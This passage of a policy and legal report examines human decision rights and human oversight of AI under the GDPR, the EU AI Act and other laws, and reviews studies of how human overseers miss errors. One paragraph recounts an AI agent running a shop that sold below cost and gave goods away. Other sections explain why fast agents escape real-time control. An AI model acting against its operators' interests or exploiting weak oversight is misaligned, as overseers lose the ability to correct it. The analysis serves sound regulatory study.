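The ban applies only to refusals, so an insurer may still let software approve an operation, handle paperwork or look for fraud. This limit makes sense if the main danger is that insurers save money by refusing care automatically, since few patients will complain about a quick approval. Patients can appeal a refusal, and an independent organisation can then review the case.

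Other states let reviewers use AI but require a qualified person to decide. Since January 2025, California has allowed only a licensed physician or another competent health professional to refuse or delay treatment on grounds of medical necessity. Insurers' AI tools there must consider the patient's own history and circumstances and may not rely only on group data. Arizona has required since mid-2026 that an insurer's medical director personally review such denials and exercise independent medical judgment.

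Laws of this type depend on how carefully the doctor reviews each claim. In 2023 the news organisation ProPublica reported that doctors at the insurer Cigna had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months with the help of an algorithm, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna disputed the report. If it is accurate, a doctor did technically make every refusal. Arizona's law would forbid the practice because 1.2 seconds is too short to exercise medical judgment, but an inspector would first have to find out how long the doctors took. In Texas, an inspector would only have to show that the algorithm had recommended the refusals.

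| Law | Who must decide | What they must look at | What the affected person can get |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A person, unless a contract, a law or explicit consent allows automation | All the relevant data, according to the 2017 guidelines | Human intervention and a chance to contest the decision |
| UK Act of 2025 | Usually nobody in advance; a person must intervene on request | All the input data and other factors, according to the ICO | Notice, human intervention and a chance to contest the decision |
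| Platform Work Directive | A person, for suspensions, terminations and similar harm | Enough to give written reasons | A reply within two weeks, then correction or compensation |
| No Robo Bosses Act | A person, for discipline and dismissal | Evidence that corroborates the system, if it was the primary evaluator | Notice, and the data on request |
| Texas insurance law | A human reviewer, without an algorithm's recommendation | The medical case | An appeal, then independent review |

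### A judge or a better machine

These statutes are based on the assumption that a human decision is worth having. To test this, suppose a woman with severe arthritis applies for a disability benefit, and eligibility depends on whether she can prepare a meal without help. Software processes her form and medical records and denies the claim. She appeals, and the government has to choose whether to send the appeal to a judge or to a more accurate system.

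The dignity argument holds that a claimant should be able to explain herself to someone who can understand what she is describing. She may be able to chop vegetables on some mornings and unable to hold a knife on others, and her medical records may not show this. But a judge who interrupts her and watches the clock would not respect her dignity either. The argument therefore supports a right to an attentive hearing, for which a human judge is necessary but not sufficient.

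An applicant also needs reasons, because she cannot dispute a refusal that she does not understand. In a speech, the CJEU judge Biltgen (2024) recalled a case in which Germany had entered alerts about two people from outside the EU, both married to EU citizens, in a shared police database. The alerts gave no reason. Spain refused the two people entry or visas because of the alerts, and the CJEU held that it should first have checked whether they were a real threat. The officials were human, but their involvement did not help the applicants because the officials had no information except the alerts. A benefits judge who sees only the software's score would be in the same position.

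The argument from answerability is more specific to people. Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson, in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), argue that in a democracy, people who judge others should be subject to judgment themselves. A benefits judge lives under the same rules as the claimant and may need the benefit one day. The judge also signs the decision, and a higher court can overturn it. This is a good reason to have a person hear the appeal, but a weaker one for having an anonymous official process the original form.

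The legal scholar Aziz Huq rejects a general right of this kind in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). Huq examines arguments from accuracy, from people's interest in participating and receiving reasons, from individual treatment and from effects on third parties, and finds that none justifies a general right. Officials also generalise about people, and nobody can inspect an official's mind. Huq would usually favour a right, enforceable in court, to a "well-calibrated machine decision". In statistics, a system is well calibrated if its probabilities match what happens. If it gives a group of claimants an 80% chance of qualifying, about 80% of them should qualify. A court could check whether this also holds for particular groups, such as women or ethnic minorities.

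Experience with benefits gives Huq some support. In the UK, about two-thirds of the claimants who have taken a refusal of the main disability benefit to a tribunal hearing in recent years have won, and people made those refusals. Claimants with strong cases are more likely to appeal, so the overall error rate must be lower, but the figure still reflects poorly on human decisions. However, people also corrected the mistakes, often after hearing the claimant speak.

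Human review can also correct individual cases while leaving a bad system running. From 2015 to 2019, Australia's "Robodebt" scheme calculated welfare debts by spreading people's yearly income evenly over the year, which produced false debts for people with irregular work. Members of the appeals tribunal ruled in individual cases that this method could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal those rulings and kept using the method on everyone else. A right to a well-calibrated decision would have allowed a single claimant to challenge the method itself.

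For the woman with arthritis, Huq's right has two weaknesses. First, no later event will show whether she really could not prepare a meal, whereas a lender can find out whether a borrower repaid. Somebody has to judge what she could do, and if the government calibrates the software against officials' past decisions, the software will reproduce their mistakes. Second, if a perfectly calibrated system refuses everyone who, like her, has a 20% chance of qualifying, one in five of those refusals will be wrong. She is appealing because she thinks hers is one of them, and evidence that the system is right on average does not show whether it was right about her.

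So her appeal should go to a judge, and the government should use the results of such appeals to find and fix faults in the software. The case for a judge would be much weaker if the software had refused her because her savings were above the legal limit. Anyone can check that against a bank statement, and software that gets it right more often than an official, and gives a decision the same day, would probably serve her better.

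## The duty to have people oversee high-risk systems

The EU's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems, even where the GDPR and other laws allow automated decisions. Article 14 sets out the provider's part of this duty, and Article 26 covers the deployer's.

Suppose a hospital buys software for emergency triage, which the Act lists as a high-risk use. The software assigns each patient one of five levels of urgency based on symptoms, age, pulse and blood pressure. It puts a 58-year-old woman with nausea and an aching jaw at level four, so she faces a long wait, but the triage nurse thinks she may be having a heart attack.

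### What the provider must build

The European Commission's *Article 14* (consolidated text, paragraph 1) requires providers to design high-risk systems, including suitable interface tools, so that people can "effectively" oversee them while they are in use. For example, if a triage system shows a nurse only a score of four, the nurse can't tell whether the score reflects the patient's jaw pain.

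Under paragraph 2, the aim of oversight is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. These include risks from foreseeable misuse as well as normal use, so the provider has to consider that a busy department may run software meant for adults on a child. Oversight matters most for risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements, such as those on data quality and accuracy.

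*Better together?* (Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi, 2025) points out that the article does not mention human autonomy, which the 2019 ethics guidelines and many scholars treat as a purpose of oversight. This omission affects how much a provider must let people do. If trials showed that nurses made triage more dangerous when they changed the software's levels, the provider could argue for restricting such changes. That argument would be much weaker under a law that protected human judgment for its own sake.

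Paragraph 3 requires oversight measures that match the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use. The provider can build measures into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. The provider might design the triage software not to assign a level when a blood pressure reading is missing. It might also instruct the hospital to have a senior nurse re-examine anyone who has waited at level four for an hour. The second measure costs the provider nothing, so the provider has a reason to leave as much oversight as it can to the hospital.

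Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, advises in its non-binding *Human oversight guideline* (2025) that a system needs more checks and stricter governance when people are less able to oversee it. The idea goes back to the EU's expert group, which accepted that intensive testing could make up for a lack of human supervision. In one of the guideline's examples, a faulty sensor in a smart insulin pump misreads the patient's blood, the system proposes the wrong dose, and the patient takes it without a doctor checking it. Since no doctor can approve every dose, a provider that followed the agency's advice would probably cap the dose and test the sensors more thoroughly.

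Paragraph 4 lists what the provider must enable overseers to do:

- understand the system's abilities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when there is reason to doubt it
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or halt it, for example with a stop button

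All of this applies only "as appropriate and proportionate". The phrase doesn't specify how well the nurse has to understand the software. She probably doesn't need to know how it weighs each symptom, but she needs to know whether it performs badly on women with unusual signs of a heart attack. The phrase also doesn't specify how long an output must stay reversible. A nurse can easily change an urgency level while the patient is in the waiting room, but not after the patient has gone home.

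The provider makes these judgments first, and an inspector or a court may later disagree. Griesel and Matschak (2025), in *Legal Requirements for Human Oversight Within the AI-Act-Proposal*, discuss the same flexibility in the Commission's 2020 White Paper on AI and think it gave providers limited room because the rules covered only high-risk systems. The same reasoning applies to the Act. Proportionality may justify a simpler explanation or a slower override, but paragraph 1 still requires effective oversight.

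### Two people for a face match

Paragraph 5 adds a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces in a crowd with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. In Baum and Laux's terms, this is the only gate in Article 14. If a stadium may lawfully use face recognition to find banned fans, two stewards must each check a match before anyone turns the visitor away, and it is not enough for one to look over the other's shoulder and agree.

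The rule has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it does not apply if EU or national law considers two checks disproportionate. These are the uses in which a false match can lead to arrest or deportation. Article 26 still provides some protection when police search recorded footage for a suspect. They generally need authorisation from a court or similar authority, within 48 hours at the latest, and they may not take a decision with adverse legal effects based solely on the match. A single officer's check might satisfy that last requirement.

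### What the deployer must do

The Act does not define the competence, training, authority and support that Article 26 requires an overseer to have. In an emergency department, competence presumably includes knowing emergency medicine, and training includes learning how this software fails. A nurse has authority if she can move a patient up the queue without asking a manager. Support would include enough colleagues on shift that she has time to examine patients.

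Corrêa and colleagues criticise the Act for lacking rules on how organisations should arrange oversight and how long it should last. A nurse in the eleventh hour of her shift may have the competence and authority that Article 26 requires but still be too tired to notice a mistake.

The 2026 amendments softened the Act's general duty on AI literacy. Firms must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they do not have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The amendments did not change Article 26, which requires overseers to have the necessary competence, so employers still may not appoint untrained ones.

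Lawyers disagree about whether the hospital has to carry out the measures the provider leaves to it, such as the senior nurse's hourly check. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) argue in *Regulating AI Agents* that it does not. In their reading, the duty to follow the provider's instructions does not clearly extend to setting up complex oversight, and the duty to monitor the system requires only passive observation. The German technology association VDE, by contrast, lists implementing oversight measures among the deployer's tasks.

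VDE has the better argument. It relies on Article 26(3), which preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its resources "for the purpose of implementing the human oversight measures indicated by the provider". Protecting a hospital's freedom to choose how to implement these measures would make little sense if the hospital could ignore them. Article 27 also requires public bodies and some other deployers to describe, before first use, how they will implement the measures.

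Gardhouse and colleagues are right that the duty can require little in practice. If the provider's instructions call only for "appropriate supervision", a hospital has almost nothing specific to implement. The provider may prefer such wording because a product that requires a senior nurse's time every hour is harder to sell.

### Who owes what to whom

The provider must give the hospital a system that people can oversee and instructions for overseeing it. The hospital must report risks and serious incidents to the provider and the authorities. It must also tell patients that the system is being used on them, and a patient seriously affected by a decision can ask what part the software played in it. National authorities enforce these duties, and a company that breaks them risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with lower limits for smaller firms.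 The woman with the aching jaw can complain to an authority, but Article 14 does not entitle her to a second examination.

The EU AI Act places no duties on a nurse who uses high-risk software. Article 14 requires the provider to design the software so that she can override it, but no provision requires her to do so when the software is wrong. That duty comes from her employment contract and the rules of her profession.

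The nurse may not be the right overseer. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop is probably you*, complains that nobody has said exactly who the overseer is. Baum and Laux warn that one person may end up both taking part in the decisions and overseeing the process, which they treat as a design problem. A nurse who confirms each urgency level sees one patient at a time. If the software ranks one woman in twenty too low, the nurse may never notice the pattern, but a doctor who compares a month of urgency levels with the final diagnoses probably would. The hospital therefore needs someone to check the records as well as someone at the desk.

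| Stage | Provider | Hospital | Nurse, on the hospital's instructions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the first patient | Designs a screen that people can interpret; explains the software's weak points and the checks it needs | Chooses and trains overseers; gives nurses authority to change a level; arranges to inform patients | Learns when not to rely on the software |
| The woman with jaw pain arrives | Has built in a way to override the level | Has enough staff on duty for the nurse to examine her | Examines her, moves her up the queue and records the reason |
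| The following month | Collects and analyses data on how the software performs | Monitors the software, for example by comparing levels with diagnoses; keeps the logs | Reports patients whom the software misjudged |
| The software seems to miss heart attacks | Investigates, then corrects or withdraws the software if it breaks the Act's rules | Informs the provider and the authority; suspends use | Triages patients without the software |

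### When the duties apply

None of this binds the hospital yet. The December 2027 date for hiring software also applies to the other uses listed in Annex III of the Act, including emergency triage, under the amending regulation (full text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Articles 14 and 26 will apply from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

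Triage software can belong to both groups. The amended Act specifies which assessment procedure the provider must follow in that case, but not which date applies. On a literal reading, the earlier date applies, because the rule for Annex III uses has no exception for medical devices.

The Act's high-risk rules cover a system that was on the market or in service before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If a provider started selling triage software in the autumn of 2027 and then left the design unchanged, a private clinic using it would have no duties under Article 26. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design doesn't change. Replacing the model inside the software would presumably count as a significant change, so the exemption favours providers who don't improve their products.

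The amendments may also narrow Article 14 for regulated products. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product rules protect people at least as well as the Act's own requirements. It may limit the Act's requirements in those areas, provided the overall level of protection does not fall. If the Commission found that the rules for medical devices already ensured equivalent oversight, the maker of an AI scanner might have to satisfy only those rules.

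### Who will define "effective"

Providers will probably learn what effective oversight means from technical standards rather than from Article 14. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that if a provider follows a harmonised standard that the Commission has approved and listed in the EU's Official Journal, the law presumes that its system complies unless an authority proves otherwise. The standards come from CEN and CENELEC, two private European standards organisations.

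The standards are late. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) set a target of the end of 2026 and asked a small group of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. Gardhouse and colleagues describe the delay as a key reason for postponing the high-risk rules. The draft on human oversight appeared in Germany in August 2026, and the public could comment on it until 7 October. CEN and CENELEC must still finish it, and the Commission must then review it, before any provider can rely on it.

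DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026, German edition) divides oversight measures into continuous monitoring, intervention after an alert, and review after the fact, according to its table of contents. One clause covers the time available to react, which for a heart attack is a matter of minutes. Another covers systems for which real-time human intervention is technically impossible. A third covers testing for automation bias, although Article 14 requires only that providers enable overseers to remain aware of it. For face recognition, the draft covers technical means of blocking matches that nobody has reviewed.

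This gives the drafting committee a good deal of power over a question that is partly political. Gardhouse and colleagues note that its members come largely from industry. Academics and civil society groups can join, but they often lack the money or don't know that they can. A hospital patients' group, for example, has an interest in how quickly a nurse must be able to override triage software, but it is unlikely to have sent anyone to the committee. On 27 November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the drafting process more transparent, according to the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

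The Commission's guidelines are incomplete too. Duball (2026) reports in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* that the Commission opened a consultation on a first set on 19 May 2026, after missing a February deadline. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI general principles* (2026) cover only whether a system is high-risk, and leave the duties of providers and deployers to later guidelines. The amended Act adds Article 26 to the subjects the guidelines must address, so the Commission could say whether a hospital has to carry out the provider's oversight measures, although a court could still disagree.

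### Korea, Colorado and Japan

South Korea's AI Framework Act took effect on 22 January 2026, so its oversight duty applies almost two years before the EU's. Businesses that develop high-impact AI, or offer products and services based on it, must have people manage and oversee that AI. High-impact uses include healthcare, hiring and loan decisions. The same article of the Act requires businesses to plan how they will manage risks, explain results and protect users, and to keep records of what they have done.

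The Korean statute does not list what an overseer must be able to do, as EU law does. It focuses on businesses that supply AI. A hospital that only uses software it has bought may count as a user, with no oversight duty of its own, whereas EU law makes the hospital responsible for choosing and supporting the overseer. Penalties are low. The science ministry can order a business to correct a violation, and a business that ignores the order can be fined up to 30 million won, roughly $20,000. The government has promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

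Colorado has moved away from a broad duty. It passed a general AI act in 2024, postponed it, and in May 2026 replaced it with a narrower law that applies from January 2027. Under the new law, someone who receives an adverse decision, such as on a job or a loan, can ask for meaningful human review to the extent commercially reasonable. The law does not require anyone to monitor the system for patterns of error that individuals can't see from their own cases.

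Japan chose not to impose an oversight duty. Under its AI Promotion Act of 2025, businesses are expected to cooperate with government policy but face no fines if they don't, and the government relies on guidelines and existing laws for particular sectors. A Japanese hospital must still follow medical safety rules. But if no sector's rules cover a system, as may be true of software that ranks job applicants, a company can run it without appointing an overseer.

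### An agent that acts in seconds

The EU wrote Article 14 before AI agents were in wide use. Gardhouse and colleagues begin with an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave large discounts to employees who asked for them. A later version, installed at the Wall Street Journal, lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. Article 14 would not have applied to either version, because running a small shop is not a high-risk use. Most agents count as AI systems under the Act, but many will fall outside its oversight duty because their uses are not high-risk either.

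The duty covers AI agents that recruit staff. For example, a recruiter might ask an agent to fill a nursing post. In forty seconds, the agent reads 300 applications, checks licences in a public register, ranks the candidates, has another company's agent invite twenty of them to a test, and rejects the rest. It finishes before the recruiter looks at the screen. The rejections may also breach Article 22 of the GDPR, but the problem under Article 14 of the EU AI Act would remain even if the agent had only drawn up the shortlist.

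Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents do not readily allow the kind of control Article 14 presupposes, in which an overseer can understand what the system is doing in real time and someone can halt or reverse its actions. A person cannot follow several agents that exchange messages faster than anyone can read, and researchers only partly understand how agents reach their decisions. An automatic shutdown works only if its designers have foreseen the events that should trigger it. Undoing an agent's work requires a safe earlier state to return to, and there may be none once the agent has sent applicants' data to another company.

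The firm that builds the recruiting agent may not understand it well either. The firm probably uses another company's model, and Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act's disclosure rules give the firm too little information about that model to help overseers interpret outputs and detect failures.

The gap is wider if an employer uses a general-purpose agent to screen applicants. Giving the agent this high-risk purpose can make the employer its provider, with all the design duties of Article 14. The original maker must then normally hand over documentation and give technical help. Under the 2026 amendments, however, it has to do neither if it clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. An employer that disregards this warning could have no access to how the agent works, yet be responsible for ensuring that people can oversee it.

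The best reply to Gardhouse and colleagues is that Article 14 allows built-in measures and asks for oversight that fits the system's level of autonomy. It does not require a person to follow every step. Permissions, approval gates and limits on scope can all provide this oversight. Griesel and Matschak report that the 2020 White Paper already counted operating limits as human oversight, including limits that make a system hand a decision to a person. Baum and Laux likewise think that limits set in advance may remain workable for agents that act too fast for people to correct. They compare this to a car's emergency brake, which nobody can supervise while it operates but whose sensitivity a person can adjust.

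The employer could let the recruiting agent read the applications and the licence register but not send rejections. The agent would prepare a list, which the recruiter would have to approve. The agent could contact only the testing company, and could contact it about only twenty people. If the employer also held all messages for a day, the recruiter could reverse a mistake. The agent would still read and rank the applications in forty seconds, and only the steps that affect people would slow down. Gardhouse and colleagues warn that oversight can destroy an agent's economic value, but here the employer would keep most of the time saved.

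These measures answer only part of the objection. Like automatic shutdowns, limits work only against harms that somebody foresaw. An agent allowed to invite only twenty people can still choose them by a criterion that disadvantages older nurses. The recruiter who approves the list may see only the agent's own summary of its reasons. Article 14 requires that she be able to interpret the output, and an approval button does not enable her to do that. Baum and Laux also distinguish limits that people inspect and revise from limits that nobody can revisit, and they regard the second kind as ordinary design. The employer's limits therefore count as oversight in their sense only if someone checks what the agent has been doing and tightens the limits when necessary.

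The reply therefore works best for an agent with narrow permissions and a record that people can read. It works badly for one with open access to a company's email, files and payment systems, because the possible harms are too varied to list in advance. Article 14 has no exception for systems that are hard to oversee. If a provider can't make such an agent possible to oversee effectively, it has to narrow what the agent can do or keep it out of high-risk uses.

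## How well human overseers perform

Laws that reserve decisions for people, or require people to oversee high-risk systems, assume that people will notice and correct a machine's errors. Researchers have tested this assumption on recruiters, bankers, programmers and volunteers. These overseers missed many errors, and some also rejected a lot of good advice.

### Recruiters and loan officers

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service, ran one of the largest experiments, reported in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Germany and Italy. Each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a loan to repay. The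 professionals earned more if they picked someone who had done well.

About a third of the professionals worked alone. Another third saw grades from a "generic" AI system that favoured men and Germans, and the rest saw grades from a "fair" system that ignored gender and nationality. The researchers told the professionals which system they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

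Despite the warning, the professionals followed the generic system as readily as the fair one and rated it just as fair. The generic system made them less likely to choose Italians. Its effect on women is less clear. Professionals who worked alone slightly favoured women. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, reports that the generic system turned this preference into a bias against women. The longer report finds the reversal mainly among male professionals.

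Yet the professionals showed little deference to the software. Even when it graded one applicant much higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from choosing at random. Lenders with the generic system earned 109.8 points on average, compared with 109.1 for lenders without AI and the 119.8 they would have earned by always following the software. In hiring, the corresponding scores were 59.9, 59.1 and 64.8. The professionals' oversight lost most of the benefit of the software's accuracy and removed only part of its discrimination. The researchers conclude that the professionals suffered more from algorithm aversion, an unwarranted distrust of software, than from automation bias.

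The experiment may overstate the ten-point loss in lending, because the researchers trained and tested the software on the same applicants. The task also gave the professionals little chance to use their experience. In interviews afterwards, participants said they were good at judging an applicant's particular circumstances, but the table of six characteristics they were given showed very few of these.

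The University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which people deferred far more. The 528 participants, all in the United States, had four minutes to choose three of five job candidates: two white men, two equally qualified Asian, Black or Hispanic men, and one unqualified candidate. For well-paid jobs, participants without AI advice chose both white candidates 49% of the time. This rose to 75% when the AI moderately favoured white candidates and to 90% when it recommended only the white candidates. It fell to 9% when the AI recommended only the Asian, Black or Hispanic candidates. Even participants who thought the advice was poor moved towards it.

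The difference between 55% and 90% is probably due to the candidates. In the American experiment they were equally good, so participants lost nothing by following the software and had little else to go on. The European professionals could see differences in income, education and age, and had their own views about them. If people do defer more when candidates are close, oversight will be weakest where discrimination is hardest to spot. Many employers rely on this kind of check. In one survey cited by the University of Washington, 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they rejected nobody without human review.

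Evidence from a real recruitment platform is more favourable to people. *Human, Algorithm, or Both?* (2026) found that recruiters who searched a CV database themselves produced lists that were fairer by gender than the software's, and that more deliberation made the lists fairer still. This is a good argument for keeping recruiters but a weaker one for human oversight, because recruiters who do their own search form a view of the candidates before seeing any software's suggestions.

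### People who supervise AI agents

AI agents give overseers more to check, since an agent may take dozens of steps before answering. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026), twelve employees of a large technology firm supervised an agent that browses the web. They could edit its plan, take over the browser and read a log of its actions. One task was to work out how much a family of four would save at an aquarium by buying annual passes instead of daily tickets. Ten of the twelve attempts ended with a wrong answer.

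The researchers then built a new interface that showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and tested it with twelve people. They measured its effects with Hedges' *g*, which expresses a difference between two conditions in standard deviations. Participants took less time to find errors (−0.65), but their accuracy barely changed (0.18). When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right (0.85). With so few participants, the true effect on accuracy could be nil or fairly large. The rise in misplaced confidence is worrying because an overseer who feels sure has no reason to look again. Participants often defended a wrong answer by saying that the agent had approached the task reasonably.

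*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports an experiment in which 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They stayed confident while missing defects that caused no visible failure, because they ran generic checks instead of looking for evidence of a particular fault.

### The earlier reviews

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green reviewed 41 policies. According to *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025), he sorted them into those that restrict solely automated decisions, those that emphasise human discretion and those that require meaningful human input. Green found that the policies often asked people to do tasks that the evidence suggests people cannot do reliably. The promise of oversight can also make it easier for a government to adopt a flawed algorithm. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues,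 2026) compares the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing for a similar reason.

In a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination did worse on tasks where people made decisions and better on tasks where they created something, such as a text. It beat both when people were better than the AI at a task, but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

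This finding is narrower than Green's criticism and more useful to a legislature. It means that a person is likely to improve a system's decisions only where the person knows or sees something the system does not. People working with AI still usually do better than people working alone, so the finding does not mean that AI makes people worse at their jobs.

The later experiments complicate this. One way to apply the meta-analysis is to give people the cases in which the AI is least certain. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tested this with 122 such questions, of which the AI had answered 46 correctly and 76 incorrectly. One form of AI help raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the questions the AI had got right, but by only 5.3 points on those it had got wrong, where it most needed correcting. The smaller gain could be due to chance.

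According to the European hiring study, overseers can fail by distrusting a machine as well as by trusting it. Most of the evidence still comes from laboratories. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that research on oversight consists mainly of artificial checking tasks and conceptual arguments, so nobody knows with much precision how often a trained nurse or loan officer catches errors at work.

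### Why errors get through

Automation bias is the best-known cause of poor oversight. In flight-simulator studies cited in the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, professional pilots made errors about 55% of the time in some situations where they had the information to catch an automated system's mistake. They either didn't look at that information or followed a faulty prompt without checking. The bias affects what people look at as well as what they conclude. It is also the only cognitive bias that the AI Act mentions, and Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that no earlier EU law explicitly named one.

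The Act does not address unwarranted distrust. A provider that trains overseers only to avoid trusting software too much could make them reject more correct outputs. The professionals in the European experiment overrode the fair system without such encouragement, partly in favour of the kind of applicant they already preferred.

People become less vigilant when there is seldom anything to find. *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) showed this with volunteers who looked for tools in cluttered images. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. As an AI system improves, its errors become rarer, so overseeing it becomes more like the search in which few images contained a tool.

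People who review AI systems' work as part of their jobs may become less careful with experience. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code written by AI agents. As the reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they wrote 22% fewer comments on particular lines. The agents' proposed changes had not become smaller, and approvals of human programmers' code fell in the same projects. The higher approval rate does not prove that more bad code got through, because the reviewers may have learned that the agents' work was good. But less careful reading would also lead to fewer comments.

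Time pressure affects even alert reviewers. The Cigna doctors who reportedly spent 1.2 seconds on each claim could not have read the files in that time. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which agents act faster than people can check, and warns that an organisation can reach this point long before a failure reveals it.

Loss of skill takes longer. The World Economic Forum's article points out that people learn to judge work by doing it, and that AI takes this practice away. A lawyer who has spent two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts may no longer notice a missing clause. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) provides some direct evidence. Doctors at four Polish centres had begun using AI that highlights possible growths in the bowel. In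 examinations without AI, they found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The two groups of patients were different, so the AI may not explain the whole drop.

### When overrides add errors

An overseer can catch many errors and still make a system less accurate. Suppose software decides 10,000 benefit claims and gets 2% of them wrong, which is 200 errors. An official reviews every decision, corrects 30% of the errors and wrongly overrides 1% of the correct decisions. She removes 60 errors (30% of 200) and adds 98 (1% of 9,800). The result is 238 wrong decisions, 38 more than without her review.

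The overseer reduces the total number of errors only if *e* × *c* is greater than (1 − *e*) × *f*, where *e* is the software's error rate, *c* is the share of errors she catches and *f* is the share of correct decisions she overrides. With her rates, the software must be wrong more than about 3.2% of the time. If an upgrade cut its error rate from 5% to 2%, she would therefore start adding errors overall, even though she works exactly as before.

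| What the official reviews | Software's errors | Errors she removes | Errors she adds | Errors left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All 10,000 claims, software wrong in 2% | 200 | 60 | 98 | 238 |
| All 10,000 claims, software wrong in 5% | 500 | 150 | 95 | 445 |
| Only the 500 least certain claims, containing half of the 200 errors | 200 | 30 | 4 | 174 |

The rates are invented, and an office would have to measure its own. The calculation also treats all errors alike. If the errors the official removes are on average more than 1.6 times as serious as those she adds, her work is still worthwhile. For example, a triage nurse who may only move patients up the queue might mistakenly make others wait somewhat longer, but a mistake she corrects could have been fatal. A law could therefore let overseers override the software freely in the safer direction and require a second opinion in the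 other.

### What the person is there to do

The calculation matters less if the official's job is something other than reducing errors. Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that legislators should decide what role a person will play before requiring that a person be involved. They think legislators too often start from a list like Fitts's and expect a combination of person and machine to have the strengths of both, when it can just as easily have the weaknesses of both.

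Crootof and colleagues identify nine roles for a human overseer. A person may correct errors, step in when a system breaks down, justify its decisions, protect the dignity of those affected, or bear responsibility. The person may also represent human judgment to the public, slow a process down, keep a job that would otherwise disappear, or help other people deal with the system.

These roles need different people and working conditions. Someone who corrects errors needs time, information independent of the software, and the power to change the result. An official who explains a refusal to a claimant needs to understand the reasons and listen well, but perhaps not to overturn anything. An official who is there to slow the process down can't do so with a target of 300 files a day. Taking responsibility is the most awkward role, because a person can be blamed for harm they had no real chance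 to prevent.

A legislature cannot tell whether its rule has worked unless it chooses among the roles. Article 14 of the AI Act makes its choice fairly clear by aiming to prevent or minimise risks, so the experiments are strong evidence against relying on it alone. They are weaker evidence against giving the woman with arthritis a human judge, because the case for a judge did not rest on accuracy alone.

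Job applicants also seem to want a person involved for reasons beyond accuracy. *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* (2026) asked people to choose between hypothetical hiring processes. They were 28.7 percentage points more likely to choose a process if a human decided after AI suggestions than if AI decided alone. A right to appeal added 15.6 points, and an audit for bias only 6.8. People valued appeals, opt-outs and audits about as much when the system made more errors, which suggests that they want these for more than fixing mistakes. The result for human decisions was less clear. Employers could exploit the preference for human decisions by having a recruiter merely click "approve".

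The law could be more specific about how the person and the machine work together. Chiodo and colleagues distinguish a person who can only stop a system, one who makes a choice at the end of its work, and one who exchanges information with it throughout. With a route planner, the driver might accept or refuse a single route, pick one of four, or answer questions about the trip while the software plans it. Chiodo and colleagues favour the last arrangement for safety because it gives people more chances to notice a problem, though it makes it harder to tell who caused a bad result.

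In its September 2026 report, the UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights listed the limits of human oversight among the problems with existing protections. It concluded that "the mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" for meaningful involvement (quoted in Crick 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). The committee wants reviewers to have enough information and independence to reach an objective view, not one simply shaped by the system's output. Many participants in the Washington experiment would have failed that test, although nobody had pressed them to agree with the software. Crick, a scientific adviser to the UK government writing in a personal capacity, adds that a reviewer needs permission and practical power to act in the time available.

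### Making oversight work

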